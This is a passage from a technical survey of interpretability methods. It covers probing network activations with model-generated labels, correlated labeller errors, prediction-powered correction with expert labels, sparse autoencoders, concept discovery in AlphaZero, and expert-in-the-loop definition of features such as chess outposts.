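Part of the shortfall may come from scoring conventions that aren't in the criteria. On six of the seven collections with graded scales, every general-purpose model gave lower scores on average than people did. A model may recognise good grammar but allow fewer mistakes than the raters do. A few graded examples in the prompt might fix this, but Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately included none.

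For features that people can recognise without special training, a good model may label more accurately than any one person. McKenzie and colleagues labelled 20 items from each test collection themselves, with two people per item. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of items but with each other on only 77.6%. These rates are about what we would expect if each person made independent mistakes 13% of the time and GPT-4o made none. But the sample is small, and GPT-4o had already removed the items it marked as ambiguous. The raters were contributors to the study, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a doctor would think of the medical records.

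### When the labeller and the probed network share a mistake

The noise formula for AUC assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the activations. This is often roughly true of human labels, but it is less plausible when the labeller and the probed network are both language models trained on similar text, because they may misunderstand a feature in the same way.

Suppose a labeller is wrong about 15% of inputs. Network A represents the feature as experts do, and network B represents it with exactly the labeller's mistakes. If the probes read these representations perfectly, the probe on A matches the experts on every input but the labels on only 85%, while the probe on B matches the labels on every input but the experts on only 85%. Anyone who scores the probes against the labels will wrongly conclude that B represents the feature better.

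Different models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the wrong judgements in which Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, was most confident. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their mistakes had been independent. For Perplexity's model the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the mistakes too. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from noisy human labels or from the unwritten grading conventions. Either way, the labels used for a probe differ from what people mean, and several models differ in the same way.

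Choosing a labeller from another company only partly reduces the risk that it shares the probed network's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are more alike among models with the same developer or architecture, but also among more accurate models. A stronger labeller makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be more likely to match the probed network's own.

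Agreement among several labellers isn't a safe check either. When Tseng and colleagues had three models discuss their labels, the models agreed almost perfectly but were still wrong in many cases where one of them had started with the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) argues more generally that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have learned only what GPT-4o counts as "high-stakes". GPT-4o wrote the training set and labelled the test sets, so the scores can't show whether this happened. Checkervarty reused those labels for the high-stakes tests. For the other two features, language models had to agree on every label, and the authors checked 30% to 40% of the examples by hand.

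### Correcting the score with expert labels

Detecting a shared mistake requires labels from outside the family of models, and a small expert sample is enough to estimate how much it matters. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-workers introduced in 2023. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) recounts, researchers now often use it to combine cheap model judgements with a few human ones. For a probe, the corrected accuracy is

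(average agreement with model labels on many inputs) + (average correction on the expert-labelled inputs)

The correction for one input is 1 if the probe agrees with the expert and 0 if not, minus the same thing for the model's label. Suppose that a probe agrees with the model's labels on 92% of 10,000 inputs. Experts label another 200, chosen at random. On those, the probe agrees with the experts 81% of the time and with the model 91% of the time, so the average correction is −0.10 and the corrected accuracy is

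0.92 + (0.81 − 0.91) = 0.82

The same sum can be written as 0.81 + (0.92 − 0.91). Written this way, the method starts from the experts' figure and raises it by 0.01, because the 200 inputs were a little harder than the 10,000. It works however biased the model's labels are. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that both samples come from the same population, so the model's bias is the same in each on average and cancels out.

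The remaining error depends mostly on how often the model and the experts disagree. With n expert-labelled inputs and N others, the standard error is

√(s²/n + v/N)

where s² is the variance of the corrections and v is the variance of the probe's agreement with the model's labels. Suppose that the two labels differ on 14% of inputs, and that the probe sides with the model on 12% and with the expert on 2%. Then s² is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. Almost all of this comes from the 200 expert labels, so labelling another 100,000 inputs with the model would hardly help.

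The 200 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 2.8 points, so the gain in this example is small. If the labels differed on more than about 16% of inputs, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the expert labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the model's part of the formula by a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) shows that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a suitable one makes it at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone.

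According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using the model's labels reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², which here is the squared correlation between the probe's agreement with the model and its agreement with the experts. In the example, R² is about 0.22, so with the best weight about 156 expert labels would suffice instead of 200.

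The expert sample has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities that the calculation takes into account. If experts label only textbook cases, they will rarely disagree with the model, and the correction will be too small. The simple formula works for accuracy, which is an average over inputs, but AUC needs a more elaborate version because it is an average over pairs of inputs.

Correcting the accuracy estimate to 0.82 does not change the probe, which still points in the direction that best fits the model's labels and will make the same mistakes. To improve it, researchers would have to rewrite the definition, or use expert answers to train the labeller or refit the probe. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) studies how to divide a small set of human labels between training the model that predicts them and correcting the final estimate, and uses each label for only one of the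 two. The same precaution makes sense for a probe, because the correction will again be too small if the probe was already trained on the 200 expert-labelled inputs.

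## Finding directions first and asking experts to name them

Every method so far starts with a feature that someone has already named and looks for it in the activations. Some researchers reverse the order. An algorithm finds recurring patterns in the activations without labels, and people then study the inputs that produce each pattern and try to work out what those inputs have in common. This could reveal features that no expert would have thought to list.

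McGrath and colleagues tried this alongside their probes, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They found several patterns in AlphaZero that people could interpret. In language models, a single activation often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to name. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) describe sparse autoencoders as the default solution to this problem.

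### How a sparse autoencoder proposes directions

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each list of activations z from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

ẑ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is zero or positive and measures how active that unit is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes each f from z as a weighted sum and sets it to zero if the result is negative. In the standard version that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained on board games, training minimises the average of

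‖z − ẑ‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalizes total activity. A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The penalty can favour directions that a person wouldn't choose. If an input's activations consist of 3 steps along one direction and 4 steps along another at right angles to it, two units, one for each direction, can rebuild them exactly with a penalty of 7λ, but a single unit that points along the combination can do the same with a penalty of 5λ. When two properties often occur together in these proportions, training favours a unit for the pair. Karvonen and colleagues found many such units in their chess model, including one for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

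To find out what a unit means, researchers run many inputs through the network and show a person the ones that activate the unit most. These examples can misrepresent the rest, so *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drew five examples from each of four levels of activity.

Judging a unit from 20 examples takes far less time than labelling thousands of inputs for a probe, but there are many more units to judge. Kim and colleagues report that a dictionary usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 units. In their study, three experts each spent about two hours on the examples and gave final verdicts on 85 to 106 units. At that pace, one expert would need 340 to 390 hours to judge every unit in the smallest dictionary, which covers one layer of one model.

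### Looking for chess ideas that people don't have

One way to reduce the number of directions is to discard most of them before an expert sees any. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with the vectors that their method found without labels. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes the whole process, from the first candidates to lessons for grandmasters.

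To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the two versions chose different moves. No expert had sorted these positions into themes. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced a chosen line of play and rejected ones, some of which branched off only after one or more moves. As with the themed puzzles, the researchers looked for a sparse vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed this requirement.

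The researchers looked for vectors in two late layers, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lacked. They based this on the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. In the nineteenth layer, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The raw inputs had almost equal ranks, 728 and 730, so more varied boards don't explain the difference.

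The first filter tested whether another network could learn from a vector. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the vector meets the same requirement. The student was the latest training checkpoint of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained the student to match the final version's moves on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

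In the published examples, students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit may have been general chess skill.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test is objective, but it compares only how AlphaZero encodes the two sets of games, so a vector can pass even if some players already know the idea.

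Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining ideas. Each studied three or four ideas, with four puzzles for each. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
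|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and no such set with 8 rises and 2 falls has a standard error below about 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would be more than two standard errors above zero, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck alone.

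It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The study compared the student networks with networks trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to distinguish this effect from learning the concepts.

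The study also didn't produce clear names. The grandmasters commented on individual puzzles, and the researchers themselves described the ideas. One idea covers two quite different plans. In the first, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In the second, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, but the researchers concede that it isn't obvious what the positions have in common.

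A direction can therefore help to teach experts before anyone can define it. But without a definition, nobody can write a labelling function for it or check whether another network has learned the same concept. Schut and colleagues looked for more clues by measuring how the new direction related to directions for known features, including some from Stockfish's evaluation code. They found links to space and to recapturing pieces, so programmed labels helped them interpret a direction they had found without such labels.

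### Using programmed labels to grade the directions

Programmed labels can also show how well a direction-finding method works. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each of two games, chess and Othello, using the activations of small language models that had learned the games from lists of moves alone. A program can reconstruct the board from the moves, so the researchers had exact labels for properties such as "there is a knight on f3".

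They used two measures, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 score of the single unit that best matches each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered by combining all the units that are right at least 95% of the time when they are active. The table shows the best results for piece positions.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
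|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the units contain most of the information about the board, but they don't split it into one unit per piece and square, as a chess player would. Reconstruction is so much higher than coverage mainly because some units represent combinations of pieces.

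For tactical features, the best single units did worse. The best unit for forks had an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe. The scores were 0.33 and 0.67 for pins, and 0.54 and 0.93 for whether the player can give check.

Even 0.54 is less impressive than it looks, because an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights reached 0.52. A unit that is always active has an F1 score of

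2p/(1 + p)

where p is the share of positions with the property. If the player can give check in 35% of positions, such a unit would score 0.52 without detecting anything. Researchers therefore need a baseline from an untrained network, which does a similar job to a control task for a probe.

Researchers could also use the exact labels to find differences between autoencoders that other measures missed. Without labels, they usually judge an autoencoder by how few units it uses and how well the network performs on the rebuilt activations. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 units were equally good by these standards, but the 8,192-unit dictionaries scored higher on both board measures.

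Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves. A unit that captures a new idea therefore does not raise an autoencoder's score, although finding new ideas is the main reason to look for directions without labels. The benchmark tests whether a method can rediscover known features, and a good score is only indirect evidence that the method's other units mean anything.

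### Sparse autoencoders and probes with few labels

Linear probes did better on the chess and Othello models, where labels were plentiful. In theory, a sparse autoencoder could be more useful when labels are scarce, because the researcher only has to choose among existing units. Suppose each unit is active on 1% of inputs, regardless of whether the feature is present. The chance that a given unit is active on all five independent positive examples is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so an accidental match is very unlikely even among 16,384 units. But a linear probe with thousands of weights can fit any ten labels perfectly.

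Noisy labels should also do less harm. Mistakes that are unrelated to the activations move every unit's AUC the same fraction of the way towards 0.5, so the best unit should stay the best, apart from chance variation.

Both advantages depend on the autoencoder having a unit that matches the feature. If the best unit for forks has an F1 score of 0.38, more or cleaner labels can help the researcher find that unit but can't improve it. Feldhus and Kopf also cite Smith and co-workers, who found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. On this evidence, a probe is the safer choice for a feature that someone can already label. The stronger case for autoencoders is that they may reveal features nobody has thought to label.

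### Naming thousands of directions automatically

If no expert has time to study every direction, a language model can suggest names. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, did this with clusters instead of directions. They took activations for words in news articles from several language models, including BERT, and sorted them into 600 clusters per layer. They then gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for a short label.

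Three people judged ChatGPT's labels for 269 groups from BERT. By majority vote, 244 labels were acceptable, and 181 of those (67% of all 269) were also accurate. The judges rated ChatGPT's label at least as good as an earlier human label for 203 groups.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes came from assigning a shared topic where there was none. It labelled a group of third-person verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". It also called a group of cricket scores "Numerical Data", but corrected the label when the researchers supplied the sentences the numbers came from.

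ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 groups that human annotators had found uninterpretable, which Mousi and colleagues count as a success. The labels may describe patterns that people missed, but a language model can produce a plausible label for almost any list of words. A better test would be whether people can use a label to predict which new words belong to the group.

The researchers also trained probes to recognise the named groups, and the published examples were 94% to 100% accurate. This is weak support for the names, because the groups came from the network's own activations and we would expect a probe to separate them equally well whether or not the names were right. The probes' selectivity, the margin over their accuracy on a control task, was only 6 to 29 percentage points.

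Later methods also test the names. Feldhus and Kopf trace the approach to Steven Bills and co-workers, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A language model then predicted each neuron's activity on new text from its description alone. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

Newer tests often use an easier question, such as whether a given text would activate the unit at all. Feldhus and Kopf consider causal tests more rigorous. In these, researchers activate a unit artificially and check whether the network's output changes as they would expect from the unit's name. For instance, a unit might activate on legal documents but have no effect on what the network writes about law.

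Feldhus and Kopf also warn that automatic names are often too broad, and that a different prompt or model can produce a different name for the same unit. When language models both write and grade the names, errors they share can go unnoticed. The same can happen when a language model labels the inputs for a probe.

### What experts found when they checked the names

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to bring people back into this process. It is a visual tool that shows a unit's examples next to names from three language models, along with automatic scores for each name. They tested it on 16,384 units from Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight language model. Three researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders looked for four kinds of problem:

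- Two units divide one idea between them in an arbitrary way.
- The names miss a pattern in the wording.
- The names miss a pattern in the context.
- The unit has no coherent pattern to name.

A classifier learned from each expert's answers and sorted the remaining units.

For each of the three experts, 45% to 51% of units ended up in the well-explained category and 43% to 46% in the category with no coherent pattern. These shares are uncertain because each expert gave final verdicts on less than 1% of the units and the classifier supplied the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set of 233 units, using the F1 score averaged over the five categories. The experts' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifiers' scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains unusually ambiguous units, so the classifiers may have done better on other units. One of the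 researchers also decided the set's labels with help from a language model, so it is not an independent standard.

A rule based only on automatic scores recognised 10% of the units that had no coherent pattern according to the reference labels. It classed 58% of them as well explained, which means it approved many plausible names for units that had no pattern to name. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of these units in their sessions, but they missed many well-explained units that the rule caught.

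An expert could see one error only by comparing two units. The first responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but only the second responded to "state". Each unit had an accurate name, but the division between them was arbitrary. Anyone who used the first unit to find words beginning with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

The suggested names could also influence the experts. One expert read the suggestion "missing" before looking at a unit's examples, found few that fitted, and rejected the name. Later, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The other two experts looked at the examples first and didn't reverse their verdicts in this way. Kim and colleagues recommend that future tools show the examples before the suggested name.

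One expert, who had previously evaluated units in spreadsheets, said the tool would have been much more convenient. All three found it hardest to decide why a name had failed, and two paid little attention to the automatic scores. One suggested checking a random sample of the classifier's verdicts, which would also have given a fairer estimate of its accuracy. Another wanted to type in new text to see whether a unit responded, because a fixed set of examples can't settle every doubt about a name.

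The participants were specialists in interpreting networks, and recognising a pattern in everyday text takes little other expertise. Naming a unit in a medical model might require a doctor. Feldhus and Kopf observed in 2025 that most naming methods had used models trained on general web text, and they recommended extending the work to law, medicine and computer code. In those fields, a curated database could do part of what board-reading code does in chess by naming the units that match its entries, leaving the others for specialists.

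### Expert features that no direction matches

Even if the names are accurate, the list may omit the feature an expert cares about. An autoencoder chooses directions that reconstruct the activations efficiently, and an expert's idea may be spread over many units or mixed with other ideas. For example, a linear probe could partly detect forks by combining many activations, but no single unit detected them nearly as well.

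Some features may not correspond to any direction in the layers that matter most. Lomasov and colleagues probed a chess network of grandmaster strength for features such as control of the centre and knight outposts. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may no longer encode these features, or may encode them in a way a linear probe can't detect. In either case, a method that looks for single directions in those layers is unlikely to find one that a chess player would call a knight outpost.

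Schut and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own search. It covers only sparse linear vectors and looks for one idea per plan, although a plan may combine several. Their grandmasters could judge the ideas it returned but could not use it to look for ideas of their own.

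## Experts as proposers of features

Schut and colleagues brought in grandmasters only after an algorithm had chosen the ideas to show them. Another approach is to ask experts at the start which features to look for. The main argument for this is that it uses their time better. At 30 seconds per position, a chess player can label 120 positions in an hour, which is too few to train and test most probes. In the same hour, the player could explain what makes a square good for a knight, and a programmer could then turn the explanation into a rule that labels any number of positions.

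The first explanation is rarely complete, though, so the expert has to see its consequences and correct it. The work is therefore a human-in-the-loop process, in which people's answers at one step change what the machine does at the next.

### The steps of the loop

1. The expert names a feature and gives clear positive examples, clear negative ones and some borderline cases.
2. An analyst or a language model drafts a rule or written definition that can label any input.
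3. The expert checks a small sample of the labels.
4. The analyst trains a probe on the labels.
5. The expert judges inputs on which the probe and the label disagree.
6. Together they revise the definition, split it into two features or drop it. If they keep it, they return to step 3.
7. Once the definition is final, the expert labels inputs that nobody has looked at, and the analyst tests the probe on them.

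Step 5 is useful because, when the probe and the label disagree about a yes-or-no feature, one of them must be wrong by the expert's standard. If the label is wrong, the definition needs work. If the probe is wrong, the definition may be fine, and the network may not represent that kind of case. McGrath and colleagues found the positions with a capturable queen by examining such disagreements. The expert should judge these inputs without seeing the label or the probe's score, since either could influence the answer, as suggested names did in the DECODE study.

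### A knight outpost in two rounds

In a hypothetical example, a strong chess player proposes the knight outpost as a feature and describes it as a knight settled in the opponent's half that pawns can't chase away. The player supplies ten clear outposts, ten knights that look similar but don't qualify, and five borderline cases. In one borderline case, no pawn can attack the knight, but the opponent can immediately trade a bishop for it.

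The analyst writes a rule for White's knights with three conditions. The knight stands on the fifth or sixth rank, a white pawn protects it, and no black pawn attacks it. A program uses this rule to label 20,000 positions, half of them positive. The player checks 30 positives and 30 negatives and rejects nine of the positives. In seven of these, Black can advance a pawn to attack the knight on the next move or soon after. The analyst therefore changes the third condition, so that no black pawn may stand on a neighbouring file on a higher rank than the knight. (This is still an approximation, because a pawn can change files by capturing.)

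After relabelling, the probe has an AUC of 0.86 on held-out labels. The player now judges 60 shuffled positions:

- 20 that the rule labels negative but the probe scores highest. The player calls 13 of them outposts, and in 11 of those a piece protects the knight instead of a pawn.
- 20 that the rule labels positive but the probe scores lowest. The player sides with the rule on 16.
- 20 chosen at random from those on which the rule and the probe agree. The player agrees with both on 19.

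The analyst changes the second condition to allow protection by a piece because the player thinks these knights are outposts. If the analyst instead changed the rule whenever its labels differed from the probe's predictions, the definition would drift towards whatever the network represents, and the probe's score would no longer test anything.

In the second round, the player checks 60 new labels and rejects only four. A new probe reaches 0.91, but the player accepts only six of the 20 lowest-scoring positives without hesitation. In the other 14, the knight is safe from pawns but has nothing to attack, or Black can exchange it at once, as in the borderline case from the start. The player concludes that "outpost" covers two ideas: a "secure knight", which pawns can't chase away, and an "effective outpost", which also has to matter in the game. The rule can label the first, but the second takes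 a strong player to judge. The analyst keeps the rule for secure knights and sets effective outposts aside until there is money for expert labels.

Finally, the player labels 200 positions from new games for the secure knight. The rule's labels match the player's on 188 of them (94%), and the probe's match the player's on 172 (86%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points). In total, the player makes 465 judgements, which take just under four hours at 30 seconds each. Labelling the 20,000 positions by hand would have taken 167 hours.

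### How much a reason is worth

In this example, the player gives reasons as well as verdicts. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) study mathematically how much such reasons help. In their setting, which Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, a learner labels examples one at a time and justifies each label by pointing to an earlier example. If the learner calls a horse a zebra and points to an earlier zebra, the teacher corrects the label and names a feature that separates the two animals, such as the lack of stripes.

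Suppose a category consists of R kinds, each defined by at most M conditions that must all hold. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that a learner who receives such reasons can learn the category with at most R × M mistakes. For example, if there were two kinds of outpost with three conditions each, six corrections would be enough, regardless of the number of positions to label.

They also construct a problem in which a learner given reasons as well as labels makes at most one mistake, while no learner given only labels can guarantee any limit. To see how this can happen, suppose the right label depends on whether a number is above a secret cutoff. If the learner gets only labels, an adversary can keep choosing numbers between the nearest known cases on either side of the cutoff, and the learner may be wrong every time. But if the cutoff is 3.7 and a teacher responds to the first mistake by saying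 "this number is above 3.7 and that one isn't", the learner knows the cutoff and need not make another.

These guarantees assume that the teacher is consistent. When the teacher sometimes gives answers that fit no definition in the allowed class, Bar Oz and colleagues show that no general method can ensure that the average number of extra mistakes shrinks towards zero, though this can be ensured for some classes. The learner must also be able to check new examples for the named feature. A program can detect stripes or a protecting pawn, but it cannot check whether a knight "dominates the position".

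### Asking for comparisons

Experts may also be unable to give their reasons. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) argues that the judgement of experts who evaluate new products and ideas often appears automatic, so it is unrealistic to assume that they all consciously follow a set of steps. It recommends mapping the cues and implicit criteria behind their judgements.

One way to find these cues is to ask people to compare examples. In *Flock* (2015), Cheng and Bernstein described a system that collects features from paid online workers. When they asked workers directly what makes a joke popular, they got answers such as "it makes me laugh", so they instead showed workers one example from each of two classes, such as a Monet and a Sisley, without saying which was which. Workers guessed and then explained how they could tell. Workers had thought less deeply about the differences in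 an earlier version that revealed the answer.

For each task, three workers made each of 100 comparisons, producing about 300 suggestions. Software grouped similar suggestions, and other workers turned each group into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?" Workers then answered ten of these questions for every example, and a machine-learning model combined the answers. The table shows accuracy on balanced sets of 200 examples (400 for Wikipedia), where guessing would score 50%.

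| Task | Workers guess directly | Model uses workers' features | Model also uses automatic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley | 64% | 74% | 77% |
| Genuine or fake hotel review | 65% | 72% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 78% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 63% | 65% |
| Answer the asker chose as best | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Truth or lie on video | 53% | 61% | – |

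On five of the six tasks, the workers' features predicted the answer better than the workers did. The workers could identify useful features but not judge how much each one mattered. When Cheng and Bernstein asked them to rank ten features by importance, the rankings were almost unrelated to how well the features predicted the answer. For example, repetition was the best predictor of a popular joke, but workers ranked it last on average. This suggests that researchers should ask people for candidate features but use data to determine which ones matter.

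Flock also has a version of step 5. It finds groups of examples that the model often gets wrong and asks workers to compare examples within those groups. For Wikipedia articles without obvious faults such as missing citations, workers suggested features of the content, such as its level of detail. Accuracy rose by 12% in the parts of the model that received new features.

Collecting and merging feature suggestions cost about $35 per task, and labelling cost about $12 per feature. In 2015, Cheng and Bernstein judged that existing software or a simple program could extract only about a quarter of the features. A language model could now label many more of the text features, but judging whether a knight "dominates the position" would still require a strong chess player or a good proxy.

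Other comparisons require people to explain even less. Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, describe a method in which people look at three photographs and say what two of them have in common. They also describe an online game in which players tell similar birds apart by uncovering small circles of a picture. The circles they choose show which parts of the bird matter, even if the players can't say why.

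Researchers can also ask the expert to change an example. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes Ziva, a tool that collects knowledge from experts for the people who build their models. One data scientist interviewed for the paper could hardly get an hour a week with an expert. In Ziva, experts sort typical texts into topics and then justify each text's label in one of five ways, such as highlighting the words that support the label or editing the text until the label no longer applies.

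Twelve people in a laboratory and 88 online workers acted as experts on restaurant reviews. In the laboratory, highlighting words took 39 seconds per review and editing took 107. Seven data scientists then ranked the five kinds of justification by usefulness. They ranked highest a method in which experts mark which words name a topic, such as food, and which words describe it. Editing tied for second, and highlighting came last.

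Experts' edits to inputs should be especially useful for probing, because each edit produces a pair of inputs that differ only in what the expert thinks is essential to the feature. For example, a chess player could move one pawn so that a knight is no longer on an outpost, and a researcher could check whether the probe's score falls.

Ziva's results also show that a few examples can leave many cases uncovered. In the laboratory, participants' lists of topics agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58, and could accommodate 25 of 36 new cases. Park and colleagues then built simple rules from ten justified reviews. With the data scientists' favourite method, the rules identified only 24.5% of positive reviews and 11.2% of negative ones, though most of the labels they assigned were correct.

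### Letting people correct rules and choose among proposals

Experts can also revise a definition drafted by a machine, which may be easier than writing one from scratch. *HEPHA* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that infers a labelling rule from a few labelled images and shows it as blocks that people can rearrange. One rule for the prothonotary warbler, a small songbird, is "(yellow breast and yellow crown) or (grey wings and no striped breast)". Users can edit a condition, lock it so that the program keeps it, or ban it from future rules.

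Sixteen people each tested HEPHA on three of four tasks, which covered bird species, glaucoma, occupations and types of room. Average accuracy was over 87% on every task. Letting people edit HEPHA's rules, rather than only label more images, raised accuracy by about 9% on the two specialised tasks, but people also spent five to six minutes longer on them. On the two everyday tasks, editing raised accuracy by about the same amount with little difference in time, which is better evidence that editing itself helped. HEPHA also beat a neural network trained on the same kind of labels by about 40%, but that comparison is less fair because HEPHA's rules used attributes that other models had already extracted, such as a bird's breast colour, while the network had to learn from raw images.

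None of the participants was a doctor or an ornithologist, and they worked from tutorials on the specialised tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the bird and glaucoma tasks were relatively simple. Experts might gain more from editing rules because they would know better which conditions are wrong. But they might also find the rules too simple to express what they know, as one participant did.

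A psychiatrist tried a similar process in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*. The user starts a concept such as "anxiety" with one or more diagnostic codes. The program then suggests further codes and medicines, favouring those that improve a prediction and resemble suggestions the user has accepted. In simulations on two data sets, with ten suggestions per concept, the definitions matched the intended concepts with about 81% accuracy, compared with 74% and 71% for the best alternatives.

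The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous" but hesitated over items that often accompany a concept without being part of it, such as type II diabetes for "overweight". The final definition of "overweight" still included two codes for type II diabetes, so a patient of normal weight with the disease would count as overweight. Because the program tends to select suggestions that improve its predictions, it may keep offering such proxies, and a tired expert may accept them. Asking for a patient with diabetes who isn't overweight would expose the problem.

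In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) generate several complete sets of concepts automatically and let an expert choose between them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a few concepts from the input, then uses only those concepts to predict the outcome. Different sets of concepts can be equally accurate, so accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the set a doctor would recognise. The method samples many sets, discards the inaccurate ones and keeps a few that differ as much as possible.

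In an artificial problem with seven valid explanations, the best versions of the method found six of them in 20 proposals. On intensive-care records, the method found four of the five concepts that the researchers had built into the outcome, such as an abnormal heart rate, but missed blood pressure. No expert took part in either test, so the results show only that the method usually proposed the right options, not whether a doctor would pick them out.

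### Which methods look inside a network

These systems build a new classifier or label a data set. None of them tests what an existing network represents. The same is true of the score in Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, though some of the methods it evaluates use networks. It covers six data sets from medicine, psychology and cosmology, and measures how closely groups of pixels, words or measurements match the units that experts use, such as organs in surgery. Where experts' regions are available, the quality of a group g is its largest overlap with any expert region e:

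(size of the part that g and e share) / (size of the area that they cover together)

The score averages this quality over all the groups that contain a given pixel, then over all pixels. A pixel in no group scores 0.

The results show a weakness in this measure. On the surgical images, putting the whole image into one group scored 0.46, while the best real method scored 0.36. The score for a single group is just the share of the image that the largest expert region fills, which averaged 46%. A score of this kind could help to check a probe if it is compared with a trivial baseline. For example, a chess player could mark the squares that make a knight an outpost, and the analyst could compare them with the squares where an edit changes the probe's score.

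Recent work with language models automates part of the loop on real activations. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to write 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in a named concept, such as gender or formality. The agent then computes

w = (average activations for positive sentences) − (average activations for negative sentences)

and scores new activations along w. This covers the drafting and fitting steps without an expert. A specialist could check 25 pairs in a few minutes, which would be a cheap addition.

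A good definition can also help in extracting the activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text using concept vectors, which are directions in a language model's activations. These vectors worked much better when the prompt defined the concept than when it contained only the sentence or a short question. A probe trained on labels still did better than them on all three themes.

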